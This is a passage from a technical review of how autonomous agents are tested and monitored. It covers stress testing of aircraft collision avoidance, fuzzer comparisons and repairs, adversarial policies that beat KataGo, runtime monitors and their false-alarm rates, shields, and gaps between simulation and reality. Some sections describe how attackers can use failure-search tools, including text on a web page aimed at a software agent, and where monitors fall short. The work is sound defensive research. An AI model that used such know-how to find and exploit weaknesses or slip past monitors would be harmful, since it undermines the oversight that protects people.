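The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a model of US radar data. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. The researchers counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

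The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. The 18% is not an estimate of risk, because the starting conditions were likely to lead to conflict and the search steered the pilots towards it. In ordinary random simulations of about 6 million encounters, near collisions occurred in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters with a later version of ACAS X, compared with 2.2 with TCAS.

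Several of the failures had a common cause that engineers could examine. In one encounter, two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the reversal of the advice came too late. In another, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues considered that combination very unlikely in operation, although their traffic model gave it a probability density about 12 times that of the altitude swap. The "most likely" failures are therefore those most likely under the model, and people who know the airspace still have to judge the results.

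The researchers reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X, a safety-critical system that the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The system's improvement over TCAS does not show how much the search reduced collision risk, because it reflects the whole design.

A variant of adaptive stress testing compares two versions of a system by running both with the same random seeds. It rewards the search for finding near collisions that occur with the new version but not with the old one. This is useful for software updates, where good average performance can hide a new weakness. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

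### Six methods under equal conditions

Most papers on search tools compare a new tool with a few rivals on tasks that its own developers chose. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of random testing and five fuzzers under the same conditions. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication results. The other four were:

- CureFuzz, which favours test cases whose outcomes a neural network predicts badly
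- G-Model, which generates test cases with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators
- SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short any run that looks too much like earlier ones
- QDFuzz, which looks for failures that differ from one another in the agent's behaviour

The researchers gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated each search five times. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground for 300 steps without falling. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car has to reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. The agents failed in 1.1% of random test cases in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA.

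To exclude impossible cases, Kang and colleagues ran a second, independently trained policy on the same test cases. They counted a failure by the tested policy only if the second policy succeeded, which proves that success was possible. This rule also discards cases that both policies failed but a better agent could handle. In CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5% of random cases.

| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | CARLA crashes |
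|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on two of the three tasks, largely because it needs no time to select test cases. On MountainCar it ran about 627,000 cases in 12 hours, while MDPFuzz ran 446,000. A higher share of MDPFuzz's cases failed, but it led random testing by only 2%. MDPFuzz's guidance helped more on BipedalWalker, where 3.3% of its cases ended in a valid crash, compared with 1.8% for random testing. SeqDivFuzz ran only about 7,400 cases there. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz both discard starting points as they run, and both ran out of them within eight hours.

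The CARLA results are much less certain. Each method ran only about 2,000 cases, and MDPFuzz's crash count had a standard deviation of 55% of its average across the five campaigns. One standard deviation below that average is about 131 crashes, fewer than random testing's 157. A developer who can run only one campaign on a computationally demanding simulator can't be confident that MDPFuzz will find more crashes than random testing.

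In these counts, two crashes are also considered different if either the start or the path to the crash differs, so thousands of crashes may come from one weakness. To check this, Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by behaviour. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's crashes fell into an average of 16.4 groups, random testing's into 15.8 and MDPFuzz's into 13.0, while the other three methods averaged only two. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only two groups, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model.

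This helps explain why MDPFuzz leads here but did badly in most of the experiments by Lin and colleagues. Once MDPFuzz finds a region where the agent fails, it can produce many more crashes nearby, which raises the count but does not help find the first failure. Lin and colleagues also used agents that failed far less often. A developer deciding whether a nearly finished agent is ready for release should care more about the search for a first failure, while one collecting training examples may want a large and varied set of failures.

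Different tools produced crashes from almost entirely different starting points. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If they catch 100 animals in each of two independent surveys and ten appear in both, the population is about 100 × 100/10 = 1,000. If only one appears in both, it is about 10,000. By this reasoning, an overlap near zero suggests that the tools have found only a small fraction of the starting points that can lead to a crash.

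The estimate cannot be exact for fuzzers, because they do not sample independently and two tools are unlikely to hit the same starting conditions when 15 or more numbers define them. Even so, one tool's failure to find new crashes is weak evidence that few remain. Kang and colleagues recommend combining tools that search in different ways and keeping random testing as a baseline, which many earlier papers left out.

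### Whether repairs make the agent safer

Pang and colleagues reported encouraging results from repairing the neural-network version of ACAS Xu. They labelled the crash sequences by hand with actions that would have avoided the collisions, then retrained the networks on these and an equal amount of ordinary data. In a new 12-hour campaign, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts was almost unchanged. However, the retest used the same fuzzer that had supplied the training data, so it could not show whether other failures had become more common.

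Kang and colleagues made that check on BipedalWalker. They retrained separate copies of the agent on crashes from each of the six methods. Each training set contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal runs, and the training procedure weighted each crash step ten times as heavily as a normal one. They then ran every method for 12 hours on every repaired agent and tested each agent on 1,000 random cases they had set aside. The original agent failed 16 of these cases.

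| Source of the crashes used for repair | Change in crashes found by the same method | By random testing | By MDPFuzz | Failures in 1,000 held-out cases | Of these, new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | 13 | 11 |
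| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | 19 | 15 |

After the agent was repaired with crashes found by QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. A developer who retested only with QDFuzz would have concluded that the agent was much safer. The 41.5% drop was the largest for any method retesting an agent repaired with its own crashes. Repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes gave the most consistent improvement, with all six methods finding between 2.0% and 79.5% fewer crashes afterwards. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes, so the number of crashes a tool finds is evidently a poor guide to their value for repair.

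The agent failed 16 held-out cases both before and after it was repaired with the crashes that SeqDivFuzz found. Of the 16 failures after the repair, 14 were new, meaning that the agent had passed those cases before. The repair had therefore fixed 14 failures and introduced 14 others. A failure rate can stay the same while the situations that are dangerous change almost completely.

Retraining on random-test crashes fixed 10 failures on held-out cases but introduced 20, raising the failure rate from 1.6% to 2.6%. If new and fixed failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten, so 1,000 cases are too few to show that retraining made the agent worse. The evidence for the apparent improvement from 16 failures to 13 is even weaker. Reliably detecting a fall from 1.6% to 1.3% would take roughly 25,000 cases for each version. That was feasible,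 since random testing runs about 445,000 BipedalWalker cases in 12 hours.

In the campaigns run before the repairs, MDPFuzz found 8,952 crashes and QDFuzz 2,418, compared with 11,945 and 7,330 in the main comparison. Kang and colleagues do not explain the gap, and for QDFuzz it is larger than the effect of the repair. They also tried repairs on only one task, because retraining the CARLA agent would have taken more than a month. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the results still give developers good reason to retest a repaired agent with tools not used in the repair and on a large new random sample.

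Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train runtime monitors, which usually detected crashes found by other tools as well.

### Attack and defence in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go. In one of its strategies, it let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

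A random sample of ordinary games would have given little warning of this failure, because normal opponents rarely create such positions. The common objection that adversarial tests use unrealistic inputs does not apply to Go, because every move was legal and Go programs are built to play against hostile opponents.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One trained the program on hand-built examples of the ring attack, another alternated between training attackers and training the defender, and the third replaced the program's usual type of neural network with a different one. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the ring strategy, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples of the strategy without fully learning to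 resist it in general.

The Go win rates can't be used to estimate how often a robotaxi will crash, because a robotaxi seldom faces an opponent that has trained for millions of games to make it fail. They do show that a system can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that a determined search can find. The Go experiments also tested repairs more strictly than rerunning a list of old failures would, because the attackers trained again against the repaired program.

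### The same tools in an attacker's hands

Tools that help developers find failures can also help other people cause them. Many of these tools don't require the source code or the network's weights. Pang and colleagues designed MDPFuzz to work on commercial products by observing only the agent's states, actions and reward. Anyone who can run an agent many times in a suitable simulator can run much the same search as its developer.

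The attacker has the easier task because one usable failure may be enough, while the developer has to find and repair every serious one. The tools also find few of the same failures, so an attacker who searches by a different method may well find a weakness that the developer missed, even if the developer's search was long and competent.

Likelihood also matters less to an attacker. Adaptive stress testing ranks improbable events low because they seldom happen by accident, but an attacker can cause some of them on purpose. A developer who expects hostile users therefore needs a separate search that ranks failures by how easily somebody could cause them. To attack an autonomous car, someone might have to position several vehicles precisely and would risk being caught. An attack on a software agent may consist only of text on a web page, which is easy to change and try again.

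Developers do have some advantages. They can search for failures before release, use internal information that outsiders lack, limit how often a user can query the system, and update every copy once they have a repair. Publishing the details of a failure before the copies are updated helps attackers, especially if the same weakness affects other products, as it did in Go. But if the details stay secret, customers and outside researchers cannot check whether the repair works, and the people exposed to the agent may not know that they are at risk.

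## Experiments with monitors that watch an agent at work

Repairs leave some failures unfixed and can introduce new ones, so developers also use runtime monitors. These have to detect problems while there is still time to act. Many experiments measure only how well a monitor predicts failures and don't use its alarms to change what the agent does.

### How SMARLA predicts a violation

SMARLA, the monitor that Zolfagharian and colleagues built, uses the agent's Q-values rather than the positions of the cars. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will earn after taking a given action. The highway car has five actions, so each state has five Q-values. If all five drop, the estimated future reward is low whichever action the agent takes, possibly because a crash is likely.

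Almost every state has slightly different action values, so SMARLA, like STARLA, groups states whose values are similar. It divides each value by a fixed width, rounds up, and treats two states as the same if all their rounded values match. With a width of 0.2, action values of 0.51 and 0.59 both become 3, while 0.61 becomes 4. This reduced 115,730 recorded highway states to 136 groups. A much smaller width leaves too many groups to learn from, and a much larger one merges safe states with dangerous ones.

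At each time step, the monitor updates a list of 136 ones and zeros that records which groups the episode has entered so far, but not how often or in what order. A random forest then turns the list into a probability by averaging the estimates of a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past episodes.

The trees disagree with one another, and SMARLA uses the disagreement to calculate a 95% confidence interval:

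average ± 1.96 × σ/√m

where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' estimates and m is the number of trees. If 100 trees give an average of 46% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval runs from about 40% to 52%. The researchers compared three rules, which raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval, the average, or the lower end reaches 50%. In this example only the first rule raises an alarm. They recommend it for their tasks because it gives the earliest warnings. The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, however. Adding trees shrinks it without adding any evidence about crashes, because all the trees learn from the same episodes.

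The researchers also tried SMARLA on two simpler tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a violation occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a violation occurs when the car crosses the left edge of the valley. The researchers ran 1,000 new episodes of each task and applied the upper-end rule.

| Task | Violations | Caught | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left to act |
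|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
| Highway Driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

The first two tasks are probably easier because the cart or car drifts towards a fixed boundary over dozens of steps. A highway collision also depends on other vehicles, some of which are out of the agent's view. The researchers suspected that the list of ones and zeros held too little information for the highway task, so they tried counting the visits to each group. Predictions late in the episode improved, but false alarms rose to 67.

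The monitor gave three steps of warning on average, but only one in the worst case. The experiment did not test whether three steps are enough, because the researchers let each episode run to its end after an alarm to check whether the prediction was right. The results therefore measure only prediction, and nobody knows how many of the 40 collisions a brake would have prevented.

### How often an alarm is right

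On the highway, SMARLA raised 86 alarms and 40 of them were right, which is 47%. Yet the paper reports a precision of 96.3% for the same task after step 10. That figure is a weighted average of two shares, the share of alarms that were right and the share of all-clears that were right. The weights are the proportions of unsafe and safe episodes, so the all-clears count for 94% of the total. Applying the same formula to the alarm counts gives

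0.059 × 40/86 + 0.941 × 895/914 ≈ 0.95

A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 94.1% of these episodes correctly. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between the two classes and also report a score that weights them equally, which levels off at about 85%.

The 40 detections and 46 false alarms come from the same episodes and threshold, but the paper may have counted them differently. Its scores at step 15 imply about 30 wrong classifications, whereas the 19 misses and 46 false alarms add up to 65. Most likely, the scores include only alarms still active at that step, and many early false alarms had stopped by then. For a car that brakes at the first alarm, 46 is the relevant number, because the car has already braked by the time a false alarm stops. Some of the 19 missed collisions may also have set off a brief alarm, but even if all of them did, only 59 of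 105 alarms (56%) would have been right.

The share of correct alarms falls much further when violations are rare. Suppose an improved agent collides in one episode in 10,000, while the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same. In 10,000 episodes, the monitor would produce on average

- correct alarms: 1 × 40/59 ≈ 0.68
- false alarms: 9,999 × 46/941 ≈ 489

About one alarm in 700 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one safe episode in 20 to about one in 15,000. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need roughly 44,000 safe episodes without a false alarm to establish that the rate was that low.

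A better agent might also trigger fewer false alarms, so the actual share of correct alarms could be higher. Whether a low share matters depends on the fallback. Easing off the accelerator 489 times does little harm, but emergency braking that often in dense traffic could cause more collisions than it prevents. A human supervisor who receives that many false alarms may start ignoring them.

### Monitors trained on crashes from fuzzing

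Kang and colleagues used the crashes from their fuzzing comparison to train monitors for BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot on rough ground. Each monitor is a neural network that classifies a clip of 25 consecutive steps as leading to a crash or not. They trained a separate monitor on the crashes from each of the six search methods, then tested every monitor on crashes from all six. Accuracy in the 36 combinations ranged from 93.17% to 100%. The monitors wrongly flagged at most 5.16% of the clips from successful runs, and fewer than 1% in 28 of the combinations.

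Crashes that different tools find therefore seem to look alike in their last moments, which is useful to a developer who has only one tool. But the accuracy figures overstate how well the monitors would perform in operation, for two reasons. First, crashes made up 30% of the samples, whereas the agent failed in only 1.6% of random test cases. Even with that many crashes, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. Second, high accuracy can hide missed crashes. The monitor trained on crashes from random testing was 93.5% accurate on those from G-Model and wrongly flagged 0.23% of the clips from successful runs. If crashes also made up 30% of the test data, nearly all the monitor's errors were missed crashes, and it missed about one in five.

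The other reason is the choice of clips. From each failed run, the researchers took the last 25 steps before the crash, and from each successful run they took 25 steps at random. A robot that has begun to topple is easier to recognise than one that is about to stumble, and by then it may be impossible to save. In operation, nobody knows in advance which steps will be the last, so the monitor has to judge the whole episode. An episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate stretches of 25. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.24% of safe stretches, and its errors are independent, it raises a false alarm in

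1 − 0.9976¹² ≈ 2.8%

of safe episodes. That is already more than the 1.6% of episodes in which the agent fails, so most alarms would be false. At 5.16% per stretch, the monitor would raise a false alarm in 47% of safe episodes.

### Shields and backup controllers

A shield blocks unsafe actions without predicting whether the agent will fail. To build one for Goodall and colleagues' Pac-Man game, engineers can start by listing every state in which the ghost has not caught the agent. They delete each state in which every action could lead to capture on the next move or to a deleted state, and repeat this until there are no more states to delete. This removes, for example, a state in which the agent is still free but is in a dead-end corridor with the ghost close behind. In every remaining state, at least one action is sure to lead to another remaining state, and the shield permits only such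 actions.

Runtime assurance (the Simplex arrangement) has to switch to the trusted backup controller while the backup can still recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup does not have to do the same job as the main controller. For a delivery drone, a backup that can only land is enough.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions |
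|---|---|---|
| Shield for absolute safety | The agent never enters an unsafe state | The model includes every possible next state, the sensors report the current state correctly, and the run starts in a safe state |
| Shield for probabilistic safety | The chance of entering an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit | As above, and the model's probabilities are right |
| Shield without prior knowledge | Only as strong as the model it learns | The data cover the situations that matter |
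| Switch to a backup controller | The system stays where the backup can keep it safe | The switch comes in time, the backup works, and the model describes the real system |

A recent experiment on a fighter jet tested such a guarantee in the air. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, which is a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along the simulated path is h, and the system blends two commands:

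command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. If it were 0.01 per foot, the backup would supply less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and all of it at zero. This gradual increase avoids the abrupt handover of a simple switch. According to the accompanying proof, the aircraft never leaves the safe region, whatever the pilot commands, provided it starts inside the region and behaves like the model. The model represents the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

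In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights, trying to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The researchers report success in all 14. In the g-force test, the model predicted that capping the command at 4 g would prevent any overshoot, but the real aircraft responded with a delay and exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The excess was harmless, but it shows that engineers have to set the limit below the point of real danger. The proof also applies to a learned policy, but the flights tested only a human pilot. Even if the tests were a fair sample of flying, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

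Machine-learning agents have flown the same aircraft under other safeguards. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s checks over 200 limits. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it does not show whether the pilots could have taken over in time.

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tested a learning-based controller on a real drone in a canyon, where unknown forces pushed it off course. Their safety check calculates every position the drone could reach if the disturbances stay within certain bounds. The system refines those bounds from flight data, which gives the controller more freedom than a fixed worst-case assumption would. The researchers report that this did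 not compromise safety. The check is valid only while the disturbances stay within the learned bounds, so a gust stronger than any in the data could invalidate it.

Faulty sensor readings undermine a shield in a different way, because it may then approve an action that is safe only in the reported state. In a simulation of crowded drone traffic, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, corrupted the satellite positions by up to 60 metres. They aimed to keep the drones 100 metres apart, using this measure of safety:

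h = (distance² − 100²) + α × (distance × rate at which the distance grows)

The constant α sets how much closing speed counts. An action is acceptable if h one second later is at least (1 − γ) times its present value, where γ is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there as long as the drone always has an acceptable action, which it may not. With α at one second, two drones 150 metres apart and closing at 40 metres per second have an h of 6,500. The drones in the study can change speed by only about 2.6 metres per second at each step, so even if one of them slows down, h falls to about −1,500 a second later. The shield then picks the least bad action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

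Zongo and Wei compared two uses of the same worst-case estimate of the other drones' positions. Using it to block or replace the policy's actions barely changed the number of near collisions. Giving the policy the worst-case positions and letting it choose its response cut near collisions by 90%. They conclude that a policy that has already learned to keep its distance can respond better than a hand-written rule. The second method has no guarantee of its own, and it would not help a policy that had never learned to avoid other aircraft.

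A shield also enforces only the rule its designers wrote, so a car whose shield prevents collisions can still follow a wrong instruction about where to go. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports simulations in which faulty commands reached a car whose low-level safety system was working, and that system alone did not keep the car on its mission.

### Robots in unfamiliar conditions

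Zolfagharian and colleagues designed the SMARLA monitor to ignore any group of states that never occurred in training and rely on the rest of the episode. They chose this over stopping the agent because such states were few and the predictions were still correct. In surroundings that differ greatly from the training data, ignoring new groups would discard the main sign that something is wrong.

A monitor that raises an alarm at everything unfamiliar will raise many false ones, because agents handle many new situations well. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore require two signs of trouble before raising an alarm. Their robots learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the monitoring problem is much the same.

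One robot monitor predicts failures by measuring how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how indecisive its policy is. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses a neural network trained on observations from successful runs to copy the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate for new observations, so a larger error indicates novelty. To measure indecision, the monitor samples many possible next movements from the policy and calculates how scattered they are. The score stays low if the samples form a few clear groups, because a robot may sensibly pass an obstacle on either side. The monitor raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period. In five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. However, it can miss a policy that moves decisively towards a mistake, because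 the indecision score stays low.

Römer and colleagues set the thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only successful runs. In its simplest form, an engineer records the peak score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the highest as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. It also no longer holds when conditions change, because the new run is not comparable with the first 19.

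*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested how well a monitor trained on one visual change works on another. OpenVLA is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, it completed 57 of 100 tasks with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. Mahato and Ren trained a simple monitor on OpenVLA's internal activity during the runs with the rectangle. They then calculated the probability that the monitor scores a step shortly before a failure higher than a step at another time, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.972 with the rectangle, but only 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead.

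The first score is probably too high, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. Even so, the monitor averaged 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. Not all were false alarms, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 such episodes, but more than three interruptions per task would make a robot hard to use.

Tests on a real robot arm gave a worse result. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, took an existing monitor that reads a policy's internal activity and tested it amid clutter, new objects and changed lighting. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right (P) and the share of failures caught (R):

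F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

| Policy | Always predict failure | Existing monitor | Monitor after training and calibration on altered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real robot with the π0 policy, the monitor did worse than a rule that labels every run a failure. That rule is useless in practice and scores well only because about 58% of the runs failed. The monitor's scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so it might do better with a well-chosen threshold. Still, a developer who had seen only the simulated results would have expected the monitor to beat the rule.

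Rajaprakash and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the monitor's training data and to the data that set its threshold. *FailBench* (2026), which compares 13 failure detectors, still describes keeping thresholds accurate under changed conditions as the open problem. The policy's own uncertainty estimates do not solve this problem because, as *GURU* (2026) notes, such estimates also get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check is most necessary. Training on altered runs prepares a monitor for the changes that engineers thought to simulate, but a robot in a home or warehouse will encounter others.

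## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in the world

Test results, like monitors, can fail to carry over to the real world. Engineers can check this directly by running the same system through the same scenario in a simulator and in reality. If the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, the test has given false confidence, while the reverse may lead engineers to waste time on a fault in the simulator.

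Few researchers have counted how often behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in the world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report pass-or-fail results or how often the automation disengaged. Far more (107) compare sensor data or perception, for example by measuring how closely simulated camera images resemble real ones, though a more realistic image may have no effect on whether the car crashes.

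### The same scenario in a simulator and on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that used a virtual copy of a Californian test site. Apollo, an open-source driving program, turned a simulated car right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, paused and walked on. The researchers varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before the pause and the length of the pause. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulated runs. The researchers then tested seven of these cases in 23 runs with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform.

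The two cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe in five of eight track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The five cases that had passed were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

The simulation results were informative, but cases that passed in simulation could still account for most unsafe runs on the track. Passing cases were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. If the track failure rates for simulated passes and failures held across all 1,294 cases, the 1,268 passes would produce about 85 unsafe runs and the 26 or so failures about 16. The passing cases' real share is probably smaller, because Fremont and colleagues chose three of the five passing cases they tested from close to the failures, and the one unsafe run came from one of those three. However, one failure in 15 runs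 is also compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Track results also varied between runs of the same case. In one case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, partly because staff had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The researchers therefore fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator. The simulated and real paths still differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the points where they were furthest apart, while repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4.

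*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested three neural networks that steered a 1:16-scale car around an 11-metre track and a virtual copy of it. The researchers degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur and fog, at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of simulated and real laps. They graded each failure by whether the car got back on the track and how early it went wrong. The grade was the same in 58% of pairs, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

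Of 86 laps that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. The overall totals suggest that about nine in ten laps that failed in simulation also failed in reality, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because the degraded images made the real car fail in 206 of the 285 laps. Deliberate attacks on the images produced the opposite bias, with the simulated car doing worse than the real one in 16 of 36 pairs and better in none.

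Stocco and colleagues also asked which simulated passes most need a real test. Rerunning the half in which the network was least certain would have caught 21 of the 25 passes that would fail on the real car. The other four were among the 44 passes left untested. Uncertainty is therefore a good way to choose which passes to test first, but low uncertainty is a weak reason to skip the rest.

The disagreements in this experiment are hard to interpret because the researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so they were comparing two policies as well as two environments. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by using the same driving software in every environment. One system steered directly from camera images and was trained only on real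 ones. The other detected obstacles by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and then planned a path.

| System and scenario | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
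| Lidar, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Five simulated runs and seven real runs failed, but no row of the results had failures in both. To find the cause, the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles on the bend. It then completed all eight runs in both environments, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real failures therefore came from perception, which the simulation made too easy.

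In mixed reality, the real car drove on the real track while software inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. This reproduced the real number of failures in every row. The numbers are small, and mixed reality has an advantage because most of what the car senses is real, but it lets developers stage collisions without damaging anything. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, uses the idea at full scale. Its *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* describes altering a truck's camera and lidar data as it drives, so that its software responds to virtual traffic.

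None of these experiments gives a rate that developers can use to convert simulated results into real ones. How closely the two agree depends on the system, the simulator and how close the chosen scenarios are to the boundary between passing and failing. Test engineers at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), similarly judge a simulator by its purpose, so one that is adequate for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They also report that newer and more realistic techniques narrow the gap between simulation and reality but do not close it.

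### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A developer can't learn how often a self-driving car will crash in ordinary traffic just from a simulator that reproduces single scenarios well. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tried to measure that rate faster by training the surrounding cars. Most of the time, these cars behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate for the added dangerous manoeuvres.

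The network learns from a reward of zero for an episode without a crash and, for an episode with one,

reward = −(P/q) × (P/q_b)

where P is the probability of the episode in natural traffic, q is its probability in the test traffic being trained, and q_b is its probability in the traffic that generates the training data. Averaged over the training episodes, this reward equals minus the variance of the estimated crash rate, apart from a constant. A high reward therefore means a precise estimate. If natural traffic produces a certain crash fairly often and the test traffic hardly ever does, P/q is large and the penalty is heavy, which pushes the network to produce that crash more often.

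Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from those moments. Feng and colleagues removed them and joined the rest together, which is why they call the method dense. In one trial, this removed 99.3% of time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to provoke crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

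The basic experiment used simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The tested car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives in natural traffic and 3.2 of every 1,000 in the trained traffic, so each crash in the trained traffic counted on average as about one 20,000th of a natural one. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives (76 million kilometres) in natural traffic and 91,000 drives (about 36,000 kilometres) in the trained traffic, or 2,100 times fewer drives. Feng and colleagues claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across different settings.

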